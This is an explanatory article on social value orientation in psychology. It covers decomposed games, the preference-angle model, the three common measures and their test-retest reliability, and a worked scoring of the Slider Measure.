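# Social value orientation: defining and measuring prosociality by how people weigh others' outcomes

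## What it means to define prosociality by preferences

Social value orientation (SVO) is the relative weight a person gives to their own and another's outcome when choosing how to allocate money, points or anything else of value. Social psychologists developed the idea from the 1960s onwards to explain why people who face the same payoffs make different choices. Researchers measure SVO by having someone make a series of small decisions, each of which sets one amount for the chooser and another for a stranger. They use the answers to sort people into a few broad types. Prosocial people prefer allocations that raise the joint payoff, make the two payoffs more equal, or both. Individualistic people prefer the highest payoff for themselves, whatever the other receives, and competitive people prefer the largest lead over the other, even if it lowers their own payoff somewhat. Psychologists call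 both individualistic and competitive people "proself". Engineers have since used the idea to model how drivers interact, and researchers have given the tests to language models.

In research on social value orientation, "prosocial" describes what a person wants to happen, whereas in ordinary speech it describes what someone does, such as helping, sharing or giving way. The same act can come from different motives. A driver on a motorway who slows to let a car in from the slip road may care whether the other driver gets in, or she may always slow at that junction out of habit. She may think the other car will pull out regardless and want to avoid being hit, or she may hope the other driver will leave room for her at the next exit. In each case she does the same thing and loses a second or two, but her behaviour in other situations will depend on her motive. A driver who yields from fear stops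 yielding when the other car hangs back, and one who hopes for a return stops when the other is about to turn off. Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007) note in *Self-Interest and Beyond* that we do not see motives directly, but infer them from how people act and react.

### The trouble with inferring motives from games

The psychologists who took up this problem worked mostly with games, in the technical sense of situations where each person's payoff also depends on what the others do. They were mainly interested in social dilemmas, in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The two-person case is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, but both are worse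 off if both confess than if both keep silent.

Laboratory versions replace the prison terms with points or money. MacCoun and Polcz (2017), in *Social Propensities*, use typical payoffs in which two cooperators get 8 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 12 while the cooperator gets nothing. Game theorists label these payoffs T for temptation (12), R for reward (8), P for punishment (4) and S for sucker (0), and any game with the order T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Some authors, including Liebrand, Wilke and colleagues (1986) in *Value Orientation and Conformity*, use the term "social dilemma" more broadly, to include games in which defecting pays only if enough of the others cooperate, or only if enough of them defect. They give congestion and hoarding as everyday examples of these games, and pollution as an example of the strict prisoner's dilemma. Most of the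 research they review concerns the strict kind.

People can cooperate or defect in such a game for several reasons. One plausible reading, which Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues adopted in the 1960s in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, is that cooperation displays trust and defection displays suspicion. But one person may defect simply to get the 12, while another may have no wish to exploit anybody and defect for fear of being left with nothing. Liebrand and colleagues call these two pressures greed and fear, and a single recorded defection could come from either.

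The second defector's choice depends on an expectation, a belief about whether the other player will cooperate. Preferences and expectations both affect what people do in a game, so researchers cannot tell from the choice alone how much each contributed. They can ask about expectations separately. Before the first of eight rounds, Liebrand and colleagues had participants write down how many times they expected each of the other players to cooperate.

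### Decomposed games

David Messick and Charles McClintock went further in 1968 and removed the other player's move. In their decomposed game, a person chooses between fixed pairs of payoffs for themselves and someone else. Suppose that someone must pick one of three options, each setting how many points, worth real money, they and an anonymous stranger will receive.

| Option | For oneself | For the other | Total | Lead over the other |
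|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 85 | 170 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| C | 85 | 15 | 100 | 70 |

Option B has the highest payoff for the chooser, so an individualistic person takes it. A prosocial person takes A, giving up 15 points so that the stranger gains 35. Option C gives the chooser no more than A does, but it leaves the stranger with almost nothing and so gives the chooser the largest lead. A competitive person takes C, giving up 15 points compared with B to widen the gap from 50 to 70.

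Nothing the stranger does can change the numbers in the table, so trust and suspicion are irrelevant to the choice. A chooser who will never meet the stranger also cannot expect a favour in return. To keep participants from thinking strategically, Liebrand and colleagues told them that they would never know the other person and that this person's choices would stay hidden. For the driver on the motorway, the equivalent would be a choice between two seconds of her own time and ten of a stranger's, with no risk of a collision and no next exit to consider.

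The separation holds only if the other person is passive. Greiff, Ackermann and Murphy (2018), in *Playing a Game or Making a Decision?*, point out that many experiments have both people choose at once and pay each of them twice, once as giver and once as receiver. Suppose two people choose this way between option A, which gives 85 to each, and option B, which gives 100 to the chooser and 50 to the other. If both pick A, each ends with 170. If both pick B, each ends with 150. If only one picks B, that person gets 185 and the other gets 135. These payoffs fit the order T > R > P > S (185 > 170 > 150 > 135), so the pair are playing a prisoner's dilemma, although each of them sees only a list of allocations.

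Greiff and colleagues put the same people through several such arrangements and found that changing how the payoffs were displayed could shift choices more than changing the situation itself. When payoffs are shown in decomposed form, people may treat a game as a solitary decision. This is somewhat reassuring for researchers who have used the double-role procedure, but it depends on participants not noticing that they are playing a game, which a design with a passive recipient does not require.

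### The preference angle

A three-option choice sorts people into types and leaves open how the types relate to one another. In 1973 Griesinger and Livingston supplied a geometric answer. Draw a plane with the payoff to oneself on the horizontal axis and the payoff to the other on the vertical axis, so that every allocation is a point. A person's orientation is then an arrow from the origin, and a single number describes it: the preference angle φ, which runs anticlockwise from the horizontal axis. The value the person gives to an allocation is

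u = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff

The cosine and sine of the arrow's angle are the two weights. Their squares always add up to one, so turning the arrow changes only the balance between self and other. A person prefers whichever available point lies furthest in the arrow's direction, and is indifferent between points on the same line at right angles to it.

Four directions serve as ideal types. Three are described above, and the fourth is the altruistic type, who prefers the highest payoff for the other person, regardless of their own payoff. The next table applies the formula to options A, B and C and to a fourth option, D, which gives 50 to oneself and 100 to the other.

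| Ideal type | φ | What u ranks by | u of A | u of B | u of C | u of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | other's payoff | 85 | 50 | 15 | **100** |
| Prosocial | 45° | sum of payoffs | **120** | 106 | 71 | 106 |
| Individualistic | 0° | own payoff | 85 | **100** | 85 | 50 |
| Competitive | −45° | own payoff minus other's | 0 | 35 | **49** | −35 |

Earlier writers had defined these motives one at a time. Griesinger and Livingston showed that the earlier definitions were particular values of one parameter, which can also describe people who fall between them. For example, moving from B to A means giving up 15 points so that the stranger gets 35 more. A person prefers A to B when 35 sin φ exceeds 15 cos φ, which happens at any angle above about 23°. Similarly, D becomes preferable to A above about 67°. Someone who picks A from the four options has therefore shown only that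 their angle lies between about 23° and 67°, a range that includes people with quite different preferences.

Researchers narrow the range by giving people many such choices. The three common tests (the Triple-Dominance Measure, the Ring Measure and the Slider Measure) differ in how finely they narrow it. The SVO score from a test is a different number from φ. A perfect altruist has a preference angle of 90°, but the highest possible score on the Slider Measure is about 61°.

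Few people fall in some regions of the circle. Past 90°, the weight on one's own payoff turns negative, and the conventional labels are "martyr" and "masochistic". At −90°, labelled "sadistic", a person cares only about making the other worse off. MacCoun and Polcz dislike such trait names, including "prosocial", because that word has many meanings that the angle does not capture. They prefer the older names for the rules themselves, such as MaxJoint for maximising the sum and MaxRel for maximising the lead. Other authors call the 45° direction "cooperative", which can be confused with cooperating in a game. A person at 45° wants a large total but may or may not cooperate on a given occasion.

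Economists study much the same thing under other names. They usually write U = x + αy, where x is one's own payoff, y is the other person's and α is the weight on the other person's payoff. Dividing the formula for u by cos φ gives the same expression with α = tan φ, so α is 0 for an individualistic person, 1 for a prosocial one and −1 for a competitive one. A pure altruist, who gives no weight to their own payoff, has no finite α. The economists' closest equivalent to SVO is "distributional preferences". Greiff and colleagues use "social preferences" for a broader family that also includes reciprocity, concern for one's image and preferences that depend on what one believes about others.

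Under this definition, self-interest is one orientation among many. In *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) argue that the selfish agent of textbook economics is a person with a perfectly individualistic SVO, and that allowing other orientations leaves the rest of rational choice theory intact. People still choose what they value most, but what they value can include other people's outcomes.

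### Where equality fits

In 1999 Paul Van Lange proposed that prosocial people pursue both a large joint payoff and an equal split. The formula for u can represent only the first. Suppose a person can divide 150 points with a stranger, keeping anywhere from 50 to 100. At 45° every division is worth the same. At 44° the best choice is to keep 100, and at 46° it is to give 100 away. No angle makes 75/75 the single best choice, although someone who cares about equality would pick it.

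Representing such a person requires another term, such as a penalty proportional to the gap between the two payoffs. Economists call this motive inequality aversion. It is a preference for small differences between payoffs, which is distinct from a preference for a large total. Murphy and colleagues consider the two motives substantially different and criticize earlier tests for failing to separate them. The three-option game above also fails to separate them. Option A has both the highest total and no gap, so a person who picks it could want either, and an altruist with only those three options would pick it too.

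Prosocial people may not be the only ones who demand equality, either. Van den Bergh, Dewitte and de Cremer (2006), in *Are prosocials unique in their egalitarianism?*, found that individualistic people also demand equal outcomes when their results depend on one another. They suggest that fairness norms can override a person's orientation. If so, an equal split in an interdependent setting is weak evidence of a prosocial preference, which is another reason to measure preferences in tasks where the other person makes no decision.

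### What the definition takes for granted

Measuring prosociality this way requires several assumptions. The first, which MacCrimmon and Messick (1976) state explicitly in *A framework for social motives*, is that a person's social motives show in their preferences over outcomes. Under this definition, someone who gives from affection and someone who gives from guilt have the same orientation if they rank allocations in the same order.

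Summarising a person's preferences in a single number also assumes that they trade their own points against another's at one fixed rate, whether the stakes are small or large. The number leaves out who the other person is. Van Lange and colleagues allow for orientations towards particular people, such as a prosocial one towards a caring father, but the standard tests involve a stranger, so they measure orientation towards strangers.

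Most users also treat the orientation as a fairly stable trait, and there is good evidence that it is. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, gave the Slider Measure to American online workers in six waves between 2015 and 2019, starting with 1,009 people. The correlation between earlier and later scores, which measures how well people kept their rank relative to one another, was 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four. Choices in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and in dictator games, where one person divides a sum with a passive other, were less stable. Scores on a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits were more stable.

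People were consistent over time in whether they considered the other person's benefit at all, but much less consistent in how much weight they gave it. On the item that contrasts a prosocial division with an altruistic one, the four-year correlation was only 0.24. An orientation is therefore much more stable than a mood, but a score from several years ago is only a rough guide to the same person today.

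The last assumption is that only outcomes matter, not how they came about. Many familiar ideas of fairness violate this assumption, and MacCoun and Polcz formalize several of them. Dividing in proportion to work requires knowing what each person contributed, and dividing by need requires knowing how badly off each was beforehand. The formula for u contains neither quantity, so it gives an 85/85 split the same value for a given person whether the two worked equally hard or one did all the work. Likewise, if only her preference angle determines her choices, the driver on the motorway will be as willing to make room for a car that has raced past the queue on the hard shoulder as for one that has waited its turn, provided the seconds lost and gained are the same.

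## Choosing and giving a test of social value orientation

Researchers usually measure a person's social value orientation with the Triple Dominance Measure, the Ring Measure or the Slider Measure. Each is a set of decomposed games with a stranger and takes only minutes. When Murphy and colleagues introduced the Slider Measure in 2011, their participants completed two of the tests on paper in under 15 minutes. The table gives one item from each test, taken from an overview by Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018), in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. In each pair of numbers, the chooser's payoff comes first.

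| Test | Questions | Sample item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple Dominance Measure | 9 | 500/500, 560/300 or 490/90 | A type, or no result |
| Ring Measure | 24 | 100/80 or 60/0 | A score in degrees, and a type |
| Slider Measure | 6, plus 9 optional | Nine steps from 100/50 to 85/85 | A score in degrees, and a type |

### What the person taking the test sees

In the Triple Dominance item, 500/500 is the prosocial choice, 560/300 the individualistic one and 490/90 the competitive one. A person who makes at least six of the nine choices of one kind is classified as that type. The questions present the options in different orders but use nearly the same amounts. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) lists all the items. The prosocial option is always an equal split of about 500 each, and the individualistic option always gives the chooser 50 to 70 points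 more and the stranger about 200 fewer. By the formula for u, the prosocial option therefore has a higher value than the individualistic one at any preference angle above a threshold of about 13° to 20°, depending on the item. Someone at 25° and someone at 60° would give the same nine answers, so the repetition shows how consistent people are but reveals little about how much weight they give the other person.

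The six-of-nine rule left 1,349 of the 8,021 people (17%) in the study by Liu and colleagues without a type, although anyone who weighed another person's points against their own at one fixed rate would nearly always get one. Some may have answered carelessly, since ticking the first option every time produces a mixture of choice types. Others may have wanted a balance, such as five prosocial choices and four individualistic ones.

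The Ring Measure has more questions but only two options in each. In the item above, the second option gives the chooser 40 fewer points and the stranger 80 fewer than the first, so only someone with a preference angle below about −27° would take it. Other items separate people at other angles, and the score combines all the answers. Some versions include losses. In one item from UBC Sauder's *Ring Measure of Social Values*, the chooser either receives $14.50 while the other person loses $3.90, or receives $13.00 while the other loses $7.00. The other two tests involve only gains, and Liu and colleagues suggest that people may become somewhat more self-directed when dividing losses. Researchers have also used a shorter Ring Measure of 12 items, but nobody has validated it thoroughly.

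The Slider Measure uses the four allocations labelled A to D in the previous section: 85/85, 100/50, 85/15 and 50/100. Each of its six primary items is a line connecting two of these points, and the person marks the allocation they like best on each line. In the item above, the first allocation is 100/50, the next 98/54, the middle one 93/68 and the last 85/85. Everyone who completes the six items gets a score, calculated from the average amounts they give to themselves and to the other person.

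Researchers need the nine optional items to reliably distinguish people who want the largest total from people who want equality. In one item, the choices run from 100 for oneself and 70 for the other person to 90 for oneself and 100 for the other. An individualistic person chooses the first end, and someone who wants the largest total chooses the second. Someone who wants equality chooses the point three-quarters of the way along, where both people get about 92. Of the 79 people in Murphy and colleagues' study who answered prosocially throughout, 54% chose closer to equality and 45% chose closer to the largest total.

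### Taking the same test twice

Murphy and colleagues compared the three tests on 56 students at a European university, who attended three sessions a week apart and took two tests at each. To give the students a reason to answer honestly, the researchers drew four participants by lottery in each session and carried out one of each winner's decisions. Winners received 81.70 Swiss francs on average.

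The Slider Measure gave the most consistent results. When people took it again, 89% got the same type, compared with 70% for the Triple Dominance Measure and 68% for the Ring Measure. The correlation between first and second scores was 0.915 for the Slider Measure and 0.599 for the Ring Measure. Answers to the Slider Measure were also transitive for 98% of people, meaning their choices fit a single ranking of the four ideal types. Only 55% of the same people gave internally consistent answers to the Ring Measure.

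The comparison with the Triple Dominance Measure is closer than these figures suggest. Of the 46 people who took it twice, ten got no type the first time, and nine of those ten got one a week later. The 70% figure counts all nine as changes. Among the 35 people who got a type both times, 31 got the same one, which is also 89%. The test's main weakness in this sample was therefore leaving some people without a type, rather than moving them from one type to another.

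The timetable also favoured the Slider Measure. Participants took it in the second and third sessions, one week apart, when they already had practice with similar questions. They took the Ring Measure in the first and third sessions, two weeks apart. Practice may well matter, judging by a study by De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*. They gave the Slider Measure once a month for six months to an initial 495 people from a representative Dutch panel. The correlation between consecutive months rose from 0.75 to 0.84, although a third of the sample had dropped out by the end and the people who stayed may have been more careful.

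Bakker and Dijkstra had already compared all three tests on students over three months, in a study published in 2021. The Slider Measure gave 78% of them the same type, the Ring Measure 71% and the Triple Dominance Measure 67%. The Slider Measure came first, as it had in 2011, but its lead was much smaller. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, who include Bakker and Dijkstra, later gave the correlation between its scores in that study as 0.60, while Frei and colleagues gave it as 0.698. The next table compares these results with others for the Slider Measure, including two that de Matos Fernandes and colleagues report from earlier work: a retest after about an hour by Ackermann and Murphy, and a study of Argentine students by Reyna and colleagues.

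| Study | Time between tests | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and Murphy | One hour | 124 | 0.72 |
| Murphy and colleagues | One week | 46, paid for choices | 0.915 |
| Frei and colleagues | One week | 820, paid | 0.79 |
| Reyna and colleagues | One week | 155, unpaid | 0.75 |
| Reyna and colleagues | One week | 62, paid | 0.35 |
| de Matos Fernandes and colleagues | One month | 495 at the start, unpaid | 0.75 to 0.84 |
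| Bakker and Dijkstra | Three months | 86 or 89 | 0.60 or 0.698 |
| de Matos Fernandes and colleagues | Five months | 495 at the start, unpaid | 0.66 |
| Frei and colleagues | Four years | 397, paid | 0.58 |

The 2011 figure of 0.915 is the highest in the table and comes from the smallest sample, so a researcher planning a study would do better to expect a correlation between 0.7 and 0.8 over a few weeks. Few people can have changed their outlook in an hour, yet the one-hour correlation is only 0.72. Much of the instability over months and years therefore probably comes from the way people answer on the day rather than from lasting changes in what they want.

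De Matos Fernandes and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation of 0.78 for the 230 people who completed all six Dutch waves. This means that differences between people accounted for roughly 78% of the variation in scores, and changes within the same person for the rest. That is good enough for comparing groups, but less adequate for acting on one person's result. About 12% of people changed type from one month to the next, most often those with scores near a boundary between types.

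Average scores can also drift when people take the test repeatedly. In the study by Frei and colleagues, the average fell by about half a degree a year over four years, perhaps because people became familiar with the task or because society changed. The drift is small, but a researcher who tests people before and after a training course still needs a second group that skips the course, or the drift will look like an effect of the course.

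### How many people of each type

In most samples, a majority of people are prosocial, a large minority are individualistic, and few are anything else. The share of competitive people depends heavily on the test.

| Sample | Test | Prosocial | Individualistic | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European students (Murphy and colleagues) | All three, averaged | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 31 countries and regions (Liu and colleagues) | Triple Dominance | 53.9% | 32.4% | 13.7% |
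| 31 countries and regions (Liu and colleagues) | Slider | 55.8% | 41.6% | 2.7% |
| Dutch panel, first month (de Matos Fernandes and colleagues) | Slider | 66.8% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The percentages in the second row leave out people without a type. With them included, the Triple Dominance Measure classified 45% of people as prosocial, 27% as individualistic and 11% as competitive. The table has no column for altruistic people because they are so rare. The Dutch panel had between one and four in any month, and the Triple Dominance Measure has no altruistic option.

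Liu and colleagues gave both tests to the same people, mostly students, so differences between samples cannot explain why the Triple Dominance Measure found five times as many competitive people as the Slider Measure. They traced much of the gap to the items. To tell a competitive person from an individualistic one, a question must include an option that increases one's lead over the other person without also giving oneself the highest payoff. Every Triple Dominance question has such an option, but only two of the six Slider items do. On the Slider item that runs from 100/50 to 85/85, for example, both types choose 100/50. Of the 913 people who scored as competitive on the Triple Dominance Measure, 532 scored as individualistic on the Slider Measure.

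It also classed 215 of them as prosocial, which the structure of the items cannot explain. Liu and colleagues suggest that a continuous line may discourage competitive choices. They also accept that a separate competitive option in every question may invite such choices from people who would not otherwise make them. They favour the first explanation because the people the Triple Dominance Measure classed as competitive differed from everyone else in other ways. Asked how many people out of 100 would return a lost wallet with the money in it, competitive people guessed 32 on average, individualistic people 37 and prosocial people 41. Competitive people were also the least likely to leave a choice for the next person when picking from a few objects, such as one green apple and several red ones. This pattern would be unlikely if most of the competitive group had been misclassified, although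 some may well have been.

The two tests assigned the same type to 69.6% of the people classified by both. This is close to the 74% that Murphy and colleagues found in 2011. Liu and colleagues estimate that agreement could reach only about 80%, because neither test is perfectly reliable. Agreement ranged from 48% in South Africa to 81% in Switzerland and was higher where competitive people were rarer. The Triple Dominance Measure classified 31.0% of the South African sample as competitive and 3.3% of the Swedish one. Some of the national samples were small, so these figures are better evidence that the tests disagree than that South Africans are unusually competitive.

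For most studies, the Slider Measure is the better choice. It gives everybody a score, and in the data from 31 countries and regions, that score was more closely related than the types from either test to trust and to leaving others a choice. The Triple Dominance Measure is preferable for studying competitive people or for comparing results with the decades of earlier work that used it. The Ring Measure has more questions and gives a less stable score, and it is now useful mainly for its items with losses and for comparison with older studies.

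### Real or hypothetical money

People dividing imaginary points can be generous without giving up any money, which is a reason to pay them according to their choices. This can be inexpensive if researchers pay only some participants or for only some decisions. Murphy and colleagues paid a few people a substantial sum each, while Frei and colleagues paid everyone for one randomly chosen decision, at 50 cents per 100 points. Paying for a single decision also discourages people from being selfish on one item and making up for it on the next.

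Most studies of social value orientation nevertheless use hypothetical payoffs, and de Matos Fernandes and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that found no pronounced difference between paid and unpaid choices. Payment alone is unlikely to explain the low test-retest correlation of 0.35 among the paid Argentine students. That group had only 62 people, and two other paid groups in the table, one of them far larger, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.915. The case for paying participants is strongest when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about costly behaviour. A study that retests people should use the same kind of payoff, real or hypothetical, both times.

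### Who the other person is

Pletzer and colleagues report that participants are usually told the other person is making the same choices, and that those choices will affect the participants' own payoffs. This can turn the task into the disguised prisoner's dilemma that Greiff and colleagues warned about. *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation SliderMeasure* (Crosetto, Weisel and Winter, 2019) describes software that offers two ways to avoid this problem.

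In the first arrangement, people give in a circle: A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Nobody gives to the person they receive from, so no two people determine each other's payoffs. A may still be generous to B in the hope that D will be generous to her. In the second arrangement, the computer forms pairs, lets both people choose and then randomly picks one person in each pair, whose choices alone take effect. This removes the chain of favours, but each person knows that their answers have only an even chance of counting. Crosetto and colleagues note that such choices may be "colder" and so more strategic or more influenced by norms. Using recipients who make no choices avoids both problems, but it requires recruiting people who produce no data.

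The other person could also be someone the participant knows, which makes sense when studying how people treat their business partners, for example. But a gift to an acquaintance may repay an old favour or invite a new one, so strangers are better for measuring a general orientation. Even so, Liu and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind hardly ever find altruism and rarely include anything likely to prompt it, such as another person's suffering. This may partly explain why the samples above include almost no altruistic people.

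### Order, display and checks

The paper version of the Slider Measure has a fixed order of items, while the online version shuffles them for each person. Shuffling spreads any effect of tiredness or earlier answers across all the items, which helps when comparing groups. With a fixed order, everyone takes the same test, which is an advantage when comparing individuals. The software by Crosetto and colleagues allows either order. One version of it can also show nine buttons instead of a slider. This loses little information, because people who take the test on paper very rarely mark a point between the nine printed allocations.

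Researchers can check whether participants understand the task. On a paper test, participants write the two amounts next to the point they have marked, and a mismatch shows that they are confused. The Dutch study began with an example question. After the test, researchers can look for intransitive answers, such as preferring the prosocial allocation to the individualistic one, the individualistic to the competitive, and the competitive to the prosocial. Bakker and Dijkstra proposed another check, which detects people whose answers point in such different directions that they largely cancel out when averaged.

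These checks can remove a lot of data. In the Dutch study, 9% of sets of answers failed the first check and 7% failed the second, and the researchers excluded the roughly 14% that failed at least one. A much stricter second check would have raised the intraclass correlation from 0.78 to 0.90, but cut the number of people with six usable results from 230 to 103. Liu and colleagues kept the 10% of their participants who gave intransitive answers, and found a similar pattern when they excluded them. People may answer inconsistently because they are careless or because they are undecided about how much a stranger's payoff matters to them. Excluding both groups will make the test look more reliable than it is for the whole population.

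## Scoring the Slider Measure and sorting people into types

The Slider Measure reduces six answers to one angle, the SVO score. Its six primary items are the lines between every pair of four allocations, each the favourite of one ideal type: 85/85 (prosocial), 100/50 (individualistic), 85/15 (competitive) and 50/100 (altruistic). The chooser's payoff comes first in each allocation. The table lists the lines in the order of the paper version, with one person's answers in the last column.

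| Item | One end | Other end | Types at the two ends | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85/85 | 85/15 | Prosocial, competitive | 85/85 |
| 2 | 85/15 | 100/50 | Competitive, individualistic | 100/50 |
| 3 | 50/100 | 85/85 | Altruistic, prosocial | 85/85 |
| 4 | 50/100 | 85/15 | Altruistic, competitive | 63/68 |
| 5 | 100/50 | 50/100 | Individualistic, altruistic | 75/75 |
| 6 | 100/50 | 85/85 | Individualistic, prosocial | 85/85 |

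### From six answers to a score

Murphy and colleagues average the six amounts for each person and apply this formula:

SVO score = arctan((mean to other − 50) / (mean to self − 50))

The person in the table kept 85 + 100 + 85 + 63 + 75 + 85 = 493 points, an average of 82.17. The other person received 85 + 50 + 85 + 68 + 75 + 85 = 448, an average of 74.67. Subtracting 50 from each average leaves 32.17 and 24.67. Dividing 24.67 by 32.17 gives 0.767, and the angle with that tangent is 37.48°.

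These are the answers of someone who wants the smallest gap between the two payoffs. Item 2 has no equal split, so this person chooses the end where the gap is 50 rather than 70. On item 4, an equal split would be about 64.6 each, which falls between two of the nine printed allocations, so this person picks the closest, 63/68. On a continuous slider, the same person could stop at 64.6 and would score 36.6°, so the format alone can shift a score by almost a degree.

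The formula subtracts 50 because the four allocations lie, apart from rounding, on a circle centred on 50/50. Measured from that centre, their angles are 45°, 0°, −45° and 90°, the preference angles of the four ideal types. Without the subtraction, someone who averaged 92.5 for themselves and 50 for the other would score 28° instead of 0°, because every payoff in the test is positive. A researcher who shrinks the payoffs so that the maximum is 10 francs must subtract 5 instead. The software by Crosetto and colleagues makes this adjustment automatically.

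### Where the boundaries come from

Murphy and colleagues worked out how each ideal type would answer all six items, treating the two prosocial motives separately.

| Ideal respondent | Mean to self | Mean to other | SVO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 70.0 | 86.7 | 61.39° |
| Prosocial, wants the largest total | 84.2 to 75.8 | 75.8 to 84.2 | 37.09° to 52.91° |
| Prosocial, wants the smallest gap | 82.2 | 74.7 | 37.48° |
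| Individualistic | 92.5 | 44.2 to 55.8 | −7.82° to 7.82° |
| Competitive | 90.0 | 38.3 | −16.26° |

Two of the rows contain ranges because some items leave the person indifferent. Every allocation on item 5 adds up to 150, so someone who cares only about the total may mark any point on it. Every allocation on item 1 gives the chooser 85, so a purely individualistic person also has no reason to prefer one to another. In both cases, a single arbitrary answer can move the score by almost 16°.

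Each boundary lies halfway between the nearest scores of two neighbouring types:

- Competitive and individualistic: (−16.26° − 7.82°) / 2 = −12.04°
- Individualistic and prosocial: (7.82° + 37.09°) / 2 = 22.45°
- Prosocial and altruistic: (52.91° + 61.39°) / 2 = 57.15°

The manual by Crosetto and colleagues prints the inequalities for the prosocial and individualistic types backwards in its main text, so programmers who use it are better off copying these boundaries from its appendix.

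The halfway points between the four types on the circle are −22.5°, 22.5° and 67.5°. The measure's middle boundary is almost exactly at 22.5°, but its outer two are each about 10° closer to the middle than the halfway points, because each ideal allocation appears on only three of the six lines. An altruistic person can choose 50/100 on items 3, 4 and 5, but the most generous options on the other three are 85/85, 100/50 and 85/85, which lower their score from 90° to 61°. A competitive person has to choose 85/85 on item 3 and 100/50 on items 5 and 6, which raises their score from −45° to −16°. For the two middle types, the forced answers lie on both sides of their ideal and largely cancel out.

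### Marking the middle of every line

Suppose someone marks the midpoint of all six lines, perhaps to finish quickly. Their average allocation is 80 to themselves and 62.5 to the other person, so their score is arctan(12.5 / 30), or 22.6°. This is just above the 22.45° boundary, so they count as prosocial.

The result follows from the test's symmetry. The four ideal allocations are spread evenly on either side of a line at 22.5°, which is also where the boundary falls, so answers that favour none of them produce a score on that line. The midpoint score ends up on the prosocial side only because the test rounds the coordinates of two points from 85.36 to 85, so nothing about these answers suggests concern for others.

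This could easily happen by accident. One version of the software by Crosetto and colleagues has a setting that starts every slider at the average of its two ends. A participant who accepted all six starting positions would be recorded as prosocial. The alternative setting uses random starting positions, which keeps these participants from all getting the same score but doesn't prevent careless answering. Random answers also produce an average score of about 23°, and most of the scores fall in the prosocial or individualistic band. Bakker and Dijkstra likewise found, in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, that the test classifies random responses unevenly.

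Group averages need the same caution. Frei and colleagues found a mean score of 23.86° across the six waves of their study and concluded that people have prosocial preferences on average. But people who picked points at random would have nearly the same mean, and a standard deviation of 12° or 13° compared with the 14° in the study. The participants differed from random responders in the shape of their distribution, which had peaks near 10° and 35°. The mean falls between the peaks and describes neither group well, so anyone reporting an average SVO score should show the distribution too.

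### Why the score is not the preference angle

The preference angle φ and the SVO score are different quantities, though both are angles and both are near zero for a selfish person. In their manual, Crosetto and colleagues treat them as the same by taking the tangent of the score as α, the weight on the other person's payoff in the economists' formula U = x + αy. Their software stores the result for use in economic models.

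People who always pick the allocation with the highest u under the preference-angle formula get the same score, 37.09°, if their preference angle is anywhere between 23.2° and 45°. Along a straight line of allocations, u rises or falls at a constant rate, so they always choose one end unless the whole line is worth the same. As the preference angle increases, their choice switches from 100/50 to 85/85 on item 6 at 23.2°, and from 100/50 to 50/100 on item 5 at 45°. Between those angles, their answers to the six items stay the same: 85/85, 100/50, 85/85, 50/100, 100/50 and 85/85.

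Repeating the calculation for the other items shows that a person who follows the formula can get only seven scores, apart from ties.

| Preference angle φ | SVO score | True α | α calculated from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to −23.2° | −16.26° | Below −0.43 | −0.29 |
| −23.2° to 0° | −7.82° | −0.43 to 0 | −0.14 |
| 0° to 22.4° | 7.82° | 0 to 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.61° | 0.41 to 0.43 | 0.55 |
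| 23.2° to 45° | 37.09° | 0.43 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 45° to 66.8° | 52.91° | 1 to 2.33 | 1.32 |
| 66.8° to 90° | 61.39° | Above 2.33 | 1.83 |

In three of the seven rows, the α calculated from the score is outside the true range. In the other four, it is one value from a range that may be wide. Someone with a score of 37.09° might value a stranger's point slightly less than half as much as one of their own, or almost equally. The manual's worked example converts a score of 22.8° into an α of 0.42, and a person who marked every midpoint would get almost exactly the same α.

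The table also helps to interpret the most common score in Murphy and colleagues' data, 7.82°. They describe it as perfectly individualistic, and the answers do fit someone who keeps as much as possible. But a purely individualistic person could mark item 1 anywhere, because the choice doesn't affect their own payoff. People with this score gave the stranger the full 85, as would anyone who puts a small positive weight on the other's payoff.

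A researcher who needs α for a model can look at where each person switches from one end of the line to the other. Someone who chooses 85/85 on item 6 and 100/50 on item 5 has an α between 0.43 and 1, and the six items cannot narrow that range further. Many people mark points in the middle of lines, which the formula predicts only when they are indifferent. These answers may be imprecise, or they may reflect a concern for equality, in which case the model needs a separate term for it. The SVO score is still useful for comparing such people, since higher scores generally go with more generous choices, but it does not correspond to any value of φ.

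### Checking for a consistent ranking

Since the six items cover every pair of ideal allocations, the answers also show how a person ranks all four. The simplest way to get the ranking is to count a mark nearer one end of an item as a preference for the allocation at that end. The person in the first table ranks the prosocial allocation first, the individualistic and altruistic ones equal second, and the competitive one last.

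Of the people Murphy and colleagues tested, 27% ranked the prosocial allocation first, followed by the individualistic, the altruistic and the competitive. Another 25% ranked the prosocial allocation first and the altruistic one second, and 13% ranked the prosocial first and the altruistic last. All three groups prefer the prosocial allocation, but they would respond quite differently if it were unavailable.

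Some sets of answers are intransitive, meaning they fit no consistent ranking of the outcomes. For example, someone might choose 85/85 over 100/50 on item 6, 100/50 over 85/15 on item 2, and 85/15 over 85/85 on item 1. The score doesn't show this inconsistency. If the same person chooses 85/85 on item 3, 50/100 on item 4 and 75/75 on item 5, they score 31.4°, an ordinary prosocial result.

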